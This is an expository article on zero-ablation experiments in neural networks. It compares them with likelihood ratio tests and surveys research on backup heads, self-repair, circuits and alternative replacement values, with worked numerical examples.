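# Testing whether a neural network component is necessary by setting its parameters to zero

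## Zeroing experiments and likelihood ratio tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the values by hand, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what a part of a trained network does. In one common experiment, called zero ablation or zeroing, they set the part to zero, run the network again and see how much worse it performs. The part, or component, may be a single weight (a parameter that multiplies a signal), a hidden unit, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in the activations, which are the values the network computes between input and output.

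When zeroing a component lowers performance, researchers often conclude that the component was necessary. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the method as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring whether the head is necessary. They call zeroing "a clear test of necessity". The likelihood ratio test, an older procedure from statistics, has a similar structure. It compares a model that contains some parameter to the same model with that parameter fixed at zero, and a theorem gives the size of the difference to expect from chance alone.

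### Zeroing a hidden unit

A network with one hidden layer computes its output in two steps. Each hidden unit $j$ takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed function $f$, and the output is a weighted sum of the results:

$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}x_k\Big), \qquad \hat{y} = c + \sum_j v_j h_j .$$

To zero unit 1, the researcher sets either $h_1$ or the unit's outgoing weight $v_1$ to 0; both have the same result. Every other weight keeps its trained value.

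Suppose a network has two hidden units, with $c = 0.2$, $v_1 = 1.5$ and $v_2 = -1.0$, and that their activations on one input are 2.0 and 0.5. The output is 0.2 + 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.7. If the right answer is 3.0, the squared error is 0.09. Without unit 1, the output is −0.3 and the squared error rises to 10.89. Without unit 2, the output is 3.2 and the squared error falls to 0.04, so the network does better on this input without that unit. The researcher therefore averages the squared error over a set of test examples.

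The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They attached a gate to each unit, a multiplier equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is removed. In one of their examples, a network with four on-off inputs and two hidden units learned a rule with an exception. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and the other the exception, which was a single case out of sixteen. To save computing time, they estimated relevance from the slope of the error at a gate value of 1. With absolute error, the estimate was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the order reversed (0.029 and 0.033), because the slope of the squared error almost vanishes on cases that the network already gets nearly right.

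Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran the full experiment on a somewhat larger network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, that classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when they zeroed one unit in the first layer and by 1.4 when they zeroed another. They set each unit's incoming weights to zero, which removed the unit only because their units had no constant term and output 0 for an input of 0. A unit with a constant term could still have output a fixed value.

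### Zeroing an attention head

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weighted average of information from the positions it can read. A matrix called the output projection combines the heads' results into an update. The layer adds this update to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read from.

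Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch $\xi_h$ on each head, so that the attention layer computes

$$\sum_h \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\},$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is head $h$'s contribution after its share of the output projection. Setting $\xi_h = 0$ removes the head at test time. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used the same switch at every token position and altered no learned parameter. It would have made no difference to the result if they had instead set the head's slice of the output projection to zero, since the product is zero either way. On multiple-choice questions about medical terms, their unmodified model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 76.05%. Zeroing one head lowered the score by 6.49 points, while none of the other four high-ranking components they zeroed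 one at a time cost more than 0.67.

Zeroing a head's parameters leaves the input and the remaining weights fixed, but it changes the activations in later layers because those layers receive a running total that lacks the head's contribution. The measured effect therefore includes all of the head's influence through later layers.

The zeros also have to go in the right place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, after the projection had mixed all the heads. Huang compared this with zeroing each head's slice of the projection's input, on all 144 heads of the small language model GPT-2. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the five heads with the largest effects under one method were all different from the top five under the other.

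For a set of heads $H$, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes the effect as $\mathcal{M}(f) - \mathcal{M}(f_H^{\text{zero}})$, the score of the full network minus the score of the zeroed one, and presents it as the answer to a "behavioral necessity question". The score $\mathcal{M}$ is usually accuracy, loss or logit difference. Accuracy is the share of right answers. Loss is typically the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the right answer, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and its effect is the zeroed network's loss minus the full network's. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), zeroing one of a small transformer's 16 heads partway through a transition in its training raised the loss by 1.41 nats, so the geometric average of the probability of the right answer fell to about a quarter of its previous value. Before the transition, no head had an effect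 as large as 0.02 nats. Logit difference is the difference between the network's raw output scores, or logits, for the correct and the incorrect answer, which *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) averages over prompts.

Accuracy and log-probability can disagree about whether zeroing had an effect. GPT-2 got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so zeroing could not lower its accuracy on them, but its average log-probability for the right answer was −7.44 nats and could still change. Researchers can also replace the head's output with its average instead of zero.

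### Likelihood and nested models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. The likelihood of a setting is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that it assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the setting with the highest likelihood. Statisticians mostly work with the logarithm of the likelihood, because the log-likelihoods of independent observations add up.

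Suppose an agronomist records the crop yield $y$ and the amount of fertiliser $x$ on 100 plots, and models the yield as $y = a + bx$ plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Fixing $b$ at zero gives a smaller model in which yield does not depend on fertiliser. The two models are nested, meaning that every distribution in the smaller one is also in the larger one. The null hypothesis is that $b = 0$. The agronomist also has to estimate $a$ and $\sigma^2$, which are called nuisance parameters because the hypothesis is not about them.

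The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gap between the two best log-likelihoods. In the notation of Chen, Moustaki and Zhang (2020), in *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables*,

$$\lambda = 2\Big(\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\ell(\theta) - \sup_{\theta\in\Theta_0}\ell(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $\Theta$ holds all the parameter settings of the larger model, and $\Theta_0$ holds those that satisfy the null hypothesis. "Sup" means the highest value attainable. There are two of them, so the analyst fits the model twice, and the nuisance parameters may take different values in the two fits. Say that with the slope free the best values are $a = 20.0$ and $b = 0.3$, and the squared errors add up to 400. With $b$ fixed at zero, the best $a$ moves up to 21.5, the mean yield, and the squared errors add up to 420.5. The log-likelihoods come to −211.2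 and −213.7, so the statistic is 5.0.

The larger model contains the smaller one, so its best fit can never be worse, and with real data it is nearly always a little better even if fertiliser does nothing. A positive value of the statistic alone therefore doesn't show that fertiliser has an effect. The agronomist also needs to know the statistic's null distribution, which describes how large it tends to be when the null hypothesis is true.

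### Wilks' theorem

Samuel Wilks derived the statistic's large-sample distribution in *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses* (1938). MIT's *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses* (2015) states the result for a larger model with $d$ free parameters and a smaller one with $m$. If the null hypothesis is true, the distribution of the statistic approaches a chi-squared distribution with $d - m$ degrees of freedom as the sample grows. A chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom is the sum of the squares of $k$ independent standard normal variables, so its mean is $k$. The limit does not depend on the true values of the nuisance parameters, so the same table can be used for many different models.

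The fertiliser test has one degree of freedom. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases and 5.0, the statistic observed here, in about 2.5%. That 2.5% is the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will mistakenly reject 5% of true null hypotheses, which is called the false positive rate. Michel and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 when they zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model. If none of the heads had any effect, about one p-value in the 96 would fall below that threshold by chance. Eight did, and for four of those heads the translations scored better without the head.

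Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how far the true parameter value is from the null value and on the amount of data. If the true slope were 0.3, the fertiliser test would detect it about 60% of the time with 100 plots and about 90% of the time with 200. A large p-value from a test with low power is therefore weak evidence that a parameter is zero.

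Fisher information measures how precisely the data can determine a parameter. The estimate is precise when the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, because small changes in the parameter then make the data much less probable. If the peak is nearly flat, many values fit about equally well. Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true value, and in large samples the variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by it. In the example, the information about the slope is about 57, which gives a standard error of 0.13. With several parameters, the information becomes a matrix, which has full rank if the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction. If the agronomist entered the same fertiliser measurement twice, with two slopes, only the sum of the slopes would affect the predictions. Raising one slope and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the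 log-likelihood unchanged, so the matrix would lose rank.

Brazzale and Mameli (2023), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, derive the chi-squared distribution for a single parameter by approximating the log-likelihood near its peak with a parabola. Twice the drop from the peak to the true value is then the curvature times the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. In large samples that difference is approximately normal with variance equal to one over the curvature, so the product is the square of a standard normal variable. In the fertiliser example, the slope of 0.3 is about 2.26 standard errors from zero, and the square of 2.26 is 5.1, close to the statistic of 5.0.

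The argument requires the log-likelihood to have the right shape near its maximum, which the theorem's conditions guarantee. The true parameter value must lie inside the permitted range rather than on its edge (a variance of zero is on the edge). Each parameter must be identified, so that different values always imply different distributions for the data. The information matrix must have full rank. Both log-likelihoods must also be actual maxima. Chen and colleagues point out that if fitting stops short of the maximum in the larger model, the statistic is too small and the p-value too large. Brazzale and Mameli also list a smooth log-likelihood, a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grow, and data that come from some distribution in the model.

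A likelihood ratio test can reject a true model too often when one of its conditions is violated. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets of 5,000 observations each from a model in which one hidden factor explains the correlations among six measurements. They tested this model against one with two factors, which violates a condition because the information matrix loses rank when the second factor is absent. The test should have rejected the true model 5% of the time, but it did so 10.8% of the time. The samples were large enough that a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference.

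### Why the two procedures look alike

Zeroing experiments and likelihood ratio tests both score a model with and without a part, and treat a large difference as evidence that the part matters. Both can use log-likelihood as the score. A language model's log-probability for the right answers is a log-likelihood, and the usual loss is the negative of its average over examples. Doubling the total change in log-likelihood therefore gives a number that resembles the statistic a likelihood ratio test compares with a chi-squared distribution.

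In Huang's results for the five heads that mattered most on a simple copying task, zeroing one head at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats per example over 100 examples that weren't used to choose the heads. The total is 41.2 nats, and doubling it, as in a likelihood ratio test, gives 82.4. If the head counts as one parameter, its on-off switch, the p-value is around 10⁻¹⁹. If each of the 49,152 weights in the head's slice of the output projection counts as a parameter, the p-value is practically 1, because a chi-squared variable with that many degrees of freedom averages 49,152. The experiment doesn't establish which count is right, or whether a chi-squared distribution applies. Under the conditions above, Wilks' theorem covers a pair of nested models, each fitted to the same data by maximum likelihood. Whether a trained network and its zeroed copy are such a pair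 has to be tested, even though the subtraction looks similar.

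## What "necessary" can mean

A researcher who zeroes an attention head, sees accuracy fall and calls the head necessary could mean any of four things:

- The dependence claim: this trained network, on these inputs, does worse without the component.
- The information claim: the network cannot do the task once the information that the component carries is gone.
- The design claim: no network of this design could do the task without the component, even after refitting, which means training the remaining parameters again.
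- The universal claim: every network that does the task has a part like this one.

A small example shows how these claims differ. Suppose a network answers "yes" when $s + u > 2.5$, where the signal $s$ is 0 or 1 and the unit $u$ outputs 2 on every input. Zeroing $u$ makes the network always answer "no", so the dependence claim is true of $u$. The information claim is false because a constant output carries no information about the input. The design claim is also false because training could lower the threshold to 0.5, and the network would then work without $u$. The network with the lower threshold is also a counterexample to the universal claim.

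The design claim is that no network of this design can do the task without the component. If a network can do the task now, this implies the dependence claim, that the network can't do the task once the component is zeroed, because the zeroed network is a network of this design without the component. The dependence claim doesn't imply the design claim, so a large drop in performance after zeroing doesn't show whether the design claim is true. If performance doesn't drop at all, the design claim is false.

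### The premises behind the usual inference

When performance falls after a component's parameters are set to zero, the conclusion that the component is necessary can rest on four premises. The first is that zeroing removes the component and disturbs nothing else. The second is that the zeroed network does about as well as the best network of the same design without the component. The third is that the drop exceeds what random variation would produce. The fourth is that the drop is large and holds beyond the sample.

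| Claim | Clean removal | Fair stand-in | More than chance | Size and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Needed | Not needed | Needed only for inputs beyond those tested | Needed only for inputs beyond those tested |
| Information | Needed, for every copy of the information | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Design | Follows from fair stand-in | Needed | Needed, across training runs | Needed |
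| Universal | Follows from fair stand-in | Needed, for every design | Needed, across networks | Needed, across designs |

A network normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, so repeating the test on the same inputs would give the same drop in performance. Uncertainty arises when the researcher generalises to other inputs. For the design claim, the relevant variation is between training runs, which start from different random weights, and a p-value calculated over test questions doesn't measure it.

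To support the information claim, zeroing must lower performance to the level the network could reach without the information. Keng and Sun's experiment on medical terms supports only the dependence claim, because the network could still answer most of the questions without its most important head. Zeroing may also leave a copy of the information elsewhere in the network.

It is a strong assumption that a network with a component zeroed is a fair stand-in for a network without that component, because training never prepared the other parameters to work without it. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide from Mechanistic Validity that applies standards from brain research to neural networks, points out that zeroing is instantaneous, so the network has no opportunity to adjust. Part of the drop in performance may reflect that lack of adjustment rather than the component being irreplaceable.

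None of the four claims describes what the component does. Mechanistic Validity notes that cutting a factory's power line stops production, but the power line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process. A component that many computations pass through can be necessary for a task in the same way.

### Backups

Suppose two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both copy the signal $s$, and the network answers "yes" when $h_1 + h_2 > 0.5$. Removing either unit changes no answers, because the other still outputs 1 whenever $s = 1$. Removing both makes the network answer "no" every time. The dependence claim is therefore true only of the pair. The information claim is still true of each unit, since both carry $s$ and the network can't do the task without it.

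Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give formal definitions that fit this case. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, and it is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output in isolation. They distinguish two kinds of necessity:

$$\text{ablation set } C:\ [M\setminus C](x) \neq M(x), \qquad \text{necessary circuit } S:\ S \cap C' \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every sufficient } C'.$$

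Here $M$ is the network, $x$ is an input, and $M \setminus C$ is the network with $C$ removed. An ablation set contains neurons that are necessary "in the current configuration of the network". This sense of "necessary" corresponds to the dependence claim. A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves no sufficient circuit intact. In the example, the two backup units together are a necessary circuit, but neither unit is a necessary circuit on its own.

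Removing one component at a time can also make a component look more important than it is. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when $s + a - b > 0.5$, and the units $a$ and $b$ both output 3 on every input. Without $a$ the network always outputs "no", and without $b$ it always outputs "yes", but without both it makes no mistakes. Each unit is an ablation set, yet neither belongs to a smallest necessary circuit, because the network contains a sufficient circuit without them. Removing components together can therefore reverse a finding that a component is necessary, as well as a finding that it is not.

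### Self-repair in language models

In self-repair, the remaining parts change their output within the same run, unlike the second unit in the backup example, which does the same thing whether or not the first is present. If the second unit computed $s - h_1$ instead of copying $s$, it would output 0 while the first unit worked and $s$ when the first was zeroed, so zeroing the first would again change no answers. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can zero the first unit while freezing the second at the value it had in the intact network. The signal would still get through if the second unit were a redundant copy, but not if it were self-repairing, because it would then be frozen at 0.

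Wang and colleagues found backups in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 completes sentences about two people. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name Mary. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output, and eight others act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the logits for the right and the wrong name. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues froze the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had hidden about two thirds of the total loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

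McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that later layers of a language model compensate when an attention layer is removed, and named this the Hydra effect. By 2024 researchers had found several mechanisms. McDougall and colleagues described a head that suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict, so removing support for the token also reduces the suppression. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They also traced part of the effect to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can enlarge the remaining contributions when one is removed. They concluded that this self-repair was noisy and probably had no single mechanism. Rescaling doesn't explain much of the name-mover result, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

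A backup that is silent in the intact network is hard to find. Gong and colleagues proved that it can have the same activations, the same slopes and the same zero effect on removal as a component that does nothing at all. No score that depends only on those measurements can separate the two. Their own method compares two removals of each candidate $u$:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

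The term $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits when $u$ alone is removed, $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ is the change when $u$ is removed after a chosen set $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. A high score means that $u$ matters more once $S$ is gone. With the name movers as $S$, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The result depended on which heads were in $S$. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher therefore needs a candidate primary set before using the method.

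Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied those neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the right answer. The results fitted a straight line:

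$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a value midway between true and false, and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is $r$'s support at the midpoint. A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and slope $\gamma_r = -1.5$ would contribute −1.0 at the normal dose and +0.5 at the midpoint. It would look like a backup after the removal, although it had been opposing the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights.

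Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. If a component switched on only after a loss, its response would stay flat and then rise. Instead, lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates for the true-or-false task by the words they promote or suppress, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. The line also flattens at doses beyond −1.

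*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also describes a gradual response in the model Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads, which copy material from earlier in the text, were removed one at a time, the backup response grew and the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from these heads to the backups did not reproduce the response, so at least in this model, the backups seem to respond to changes that reach them through other components.

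Under both accounts, the network depends little on the component in the sense that removing it alone reduces performance only slightly, but the accounts explain this small drop differently. If a dormant backup takes over, the component was contributing much more than the drop suggests. If a counterweight was already cancelling most of the component's contribution, the drop is a fair measure of their combined effect.

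### Self-repair or redundancy in tabular models

Tabular foundation models are transformers that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped one layer at a time in six of these models and tracked how well a separately trained decoder could read the answer from each later layer. Performance typically dropped after the skipped layer and then recovered, and they concluded that self-repair generally occurs unless the skipped layer is the first.

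The recovery supports a weaker conclusion. Later layers might change what they do in response to the removal, or their usual computation might happen to repeat the missing work. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it leaves all later layers free to respond. Freezing the later layers at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, would distinguish them. Redundancy is plausible here because Balef and colleagues found that neighbouring layers produce very similar representations and that several models seem to refine a prediction through overlapping steps.

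*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a clearer case of redundancy. The model TabICLv2 has two routes for keeping track of the columns within a row: a position code, and extra columns grouped with each column. Removing either one alone did not lower accuracy. Removing both, without retraining, lowered accuracy on a stress test to the majority baseline, the score for always guessing the most common label. Another model, Mitra, had no second route, so removing only its attention within rows lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.08.

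### Heads that matter as a group

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model with eight layers of 16 heads on children's stories. Some of the texts contained a secret code word that the model had to repeat later. Four heads in the first layer paid unusual attention to the place where the code word first appeared. The fully trained model had an accuracy of 0.843, and Xu zeroed these heads separately and together:

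| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 |

The four single drops add up to 0.366, while the joint drop is 0.692. A researcher who tested one head at a time would probably dismiss head 3, whose removal causes a drop of about one percentage point. The comparison with four other heads shows that removing just any four heads from that layer doesn't have the same effect.

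The joint result shows that accuracy depends on the group of heads, but not that it depends on each one. Xu writes that the full effect requires removing all four heads, but the experiment didn't test removing two or three. If removing heads 6, 14 and 15 had also lowered accuracy to 0.151, also removing head 3 would have made no difference. Joint removal can reveal a dependence that single removals miss, but finding out which heads are responsible requires testing smaller combinations.

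Xu also trained the same design from six random starting points, and all six networks learned the task. In a second network, removing four heads from the last two layers lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing the heads in the same positions from the first network left its accuracy almost unchanged at 0.838, and removing all 32 heads in its last two layers still left it at 0.826. One trained network can therefore depend on a head that another of the same design doesn't need, which is evidence against both the design claim and the universal claim for those late heads.

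The reverse comparison is less clear. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 from the second network's first layer lowered accuracy to 0.251, and Xu infers that both networks use these heads. But the control in the second network removed random heads from the last two layers, not the first, so the drop doesn't show that these four heads matter more than the other twelve in that layer.

### Dependence acquired in training

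A network can come to depend on a component even if it could have learned the task without that component. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) simulated 2,000 recurrently connected neurons together with 40 cells modelled on von Economo neurons, a rare type of brain cell that disappears early in one form of dementia. The 40 cells provided a direct path from input to output. Social learning motivated the study, but the task was to sort patterns of simulated nerve impulses into high and low activity.

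In one experiment, Keskin removed the cells at different points in a training run of 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and then continued training. A network counted as failing if its accuracy never reached 0.80. None of the 13 networks trained without the cells from the start failed. Two of 13 failed when the cells were removed at epoch 5, one of 12 at epoch 10, and one of 12 at epoch 25. A network with one set of starting weights reached an accuracy of 0.995 when trained without the cells from the start, but only 0.530 when they were removed at epoch 5. According to Keskin, the other neurons had adapted to signals from the cells and could no longer learn properly without them.

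The counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. If removing the cells at epoch 5 made no difference, both failures would still fall in that group of 13 by chance about 24% of the time. The absence of failures in the group trained without the cells is also unusual. In the main experiment, 15 of 50 networks without the cells failed, compared with one of 50 with them. At a failure rate of 30%, all 13 networks would succeed only about 1% of the time. The cells clearly made learning more reliable in the main experiment, but the evidence that removing them midway is worse than never having them comes mostly from a few networks.

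Even so, the study separates the claims well. The 35 networks that learned without the cells reached an average accuracy of 0.986, against 0.990 for networks with them, so the design claim is false. Keskin also zeroed the cells in 20 fully trained networks. Sixteen were unaffected and three got slightly worse, but the accuracy of one fell from 0.989 to 0.620. The dependence claim is true of that network, although many others of the same design learned the task without the cells. A large drop after zeroing can therefore reflect how one training run turned out rather than what the task requires.

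Training an alternative network can also refute the universal claim that every network for the task needs a given component. Balef and colleagues built a tabular model that applies a single layer repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-layer model with 20% of the parameters. A network can therefore do the task without six separately trained layers, even if skipping a layer makes the six-layer model perform worse.

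### Sufficient without being necessary

Zeroing a component's parameters tests whether the network can do without it. Activation patching, which is often used alongside zeroing, tests whether the component can change the answer by itself. The researcher runs the network on one input, copies the component's activation into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Mechanistic Validity compares zeroing to damaging a brain region and patching to stimulating it. If a region has a backup, damaging it can leave behavior intact even though stimulating it changes behavior.

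Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, worked out why the tests can disagree. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the activation of component $i$ on input $x$, and $\beta_i$ its weight in the final score. Patching from input $A$ into input $B$, and removing the component on input $B$, change the score by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big), \qquad \text{removal: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

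The change made by patching a component depends on the difference between its activations on the two inputs, while the change made by removing it depends only on its activation on the second input. Either change can be large when the other is small.

Patching and removal can lead to different conclusions about a component, even when neither component changes its output in response to the other's removal. Suppose two components each output 1 on input $A$ and −0.5 on input $B$, and the network decides by the sign of their sum, which is 2 for $A$ and −1 for $B$. Patching one component's output from $A$ into $B$ gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Removing one component on $B$ gives −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer but not necessary for keeping it.

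Khemais found a similar pattern in a small transformer that had to look up values by key. A marker in the question showed whether the key was plain or coded. Patching the output of one part of the first layer between the two formats changed the answer 85% of the time. After Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the weights, the network still correctly answered 57% of the questions with coded keys. The site was therefore sufficient under patching, but the network did not need it to answer most of those questions.

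That result counts as a failure only for the information claim. In nearly all of the remaining answers, the network treated a coded key as if it were plain, which suggests that it had lost its ability to decode on many inputs. The result fits the weaker claim that the network does worse without the site. Whether a component fails the necessity test can depend on whether the test requires complete failure or only some loss, and an experimenter should decide which before looking at the score.

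Patching also shows sufficiency only in a limited sense, because the rest of the network stays in place and may produce much of the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues define a sufficient circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour with everything else removed.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may contain many circuits that are sufficient in this stricter sense. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that got every answer right in isolation. On average, the units in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways. Across networks of different sizes, they found none with exactly one interpretation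 of this kind.

The figure of 85 overstates the number of separate solutions, because a working circuit often still works with an unnecessary connection added, and Méloux and colleagues counted both versions. The networks were also tiny. As a partial check on larger networks, the researchers trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, examined its last few layers, and found 3,209 working circuits there.

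A component can be necessary for one circuit without being necessary for the network's behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit that stops working when any of its members is removed. Each member is necessary for that circuit, but if another circuit in the network does the same job without some of those members, they aren't necessary for the behaviour. Two researchers could each find a working circuit, test it carefully and publish different lists of "necessary" heads for the same network. Both lists could describe their circuits accurately, but only the heads that appear in every circuit sufficient for the behaviour would be individually necessary for it.

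Checking every circuit is rarely possible. GPT-2's 144 heads can be combined in about $2 \times 10^{43}$ ways. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small necessary circuit is NP-hard for networks of simple layered units, so a fast general method for finding one would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Researchers can instead list a few suspected components and test whether the behaviour survives the removal of each combination of them. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, including the empty one, which is few enough to test. The result covers only the listed components, so the list could still omit a backup that nobody suspected.

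## What zeroing removes and what it disturbs

The usual inference first assumes that zeroing a component removes it and disturbs nothing else. But zero may be a value that later layers never received during training, so the network may fail because of the unfamiliar value rather than because it lacks the component. An unimportant component can then look necessary. Zeroing may also leave the information that the component carried elsewhere in the same layer, so information that the network needs can look unimportant.

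*Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output on input $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

The constant $\mu$ is the head's average output, and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on the input $x$. Only the deviation can carry information about the input, but zeroing removes both parts. Suppose one channel of a head's output averages 5 and normally stays within 0.2 of that average. Zeroing the head moves the channel 5 away from its average.

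### Four replacement values

Researchers can put other values in the component's place. Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output when the researcher replaces $A(x)$ with $a$ and leaves everything else alone. $X'$ is another input, drawn at random from the same task. The four main methods answer different questions:

| Replacement | Changed network | Question |
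|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M_A(x, 0)$ | What happens if the component's output is switched off entirely? |
| Mean | $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ | What happens if the output stays at its average level? |
| Resample | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ | Does it matter that the output belongs to this input? |
| Optimal | $M_A(x, a^*)$ | How well can the network do with the best fixed value? |

The small examples below show how the answers can differ. In each row, a unit outputs $u$, and the rest of the network computes the final output from $u$. The last four columns give the average squared change in the final output.

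| Unit's output $u$ | Final output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | $u$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | $u^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | $u$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The unit that always outputs 2 carries no information about the input, yet zeroing it changes the result. With the other methods, nothing changes.

Suppose a unit $u$ outputs 1 and −1 equally often, and the final output is $u^2$. The final output is always 1, so the unit's sign makes no difference. Zeroing the unit still changes the result, because the unit never normally outputs 0. Mean replacement fails in the same way, since the unit's mean output is also 0. Kadem and Zheng note that using averages reduces the risk of activations that never occur normally, but this example shows that the risk remains.

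When the final output is $u$ itself, the network needs the unit. Resampling then gives the largest change because it inserts the wrong sign half the time, which is worse than inserting no sign.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask for the best performance that the network could have achieved without the component. Their method replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

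$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the changed network's predictions differ from those of the intact network $M$, so it is zero if the predictions are the same. There is no general formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the value in the direction that lowers the loss.

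The loss measured this way, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, is never larger than the loss $\Delta$ from any other replacement that ignores the current input. Such a replacement uses some value $A'$, fixed or random, that is independent of the input. Its loss is therefore an average of $g$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{A'}[g(A')] \ \ge\ \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

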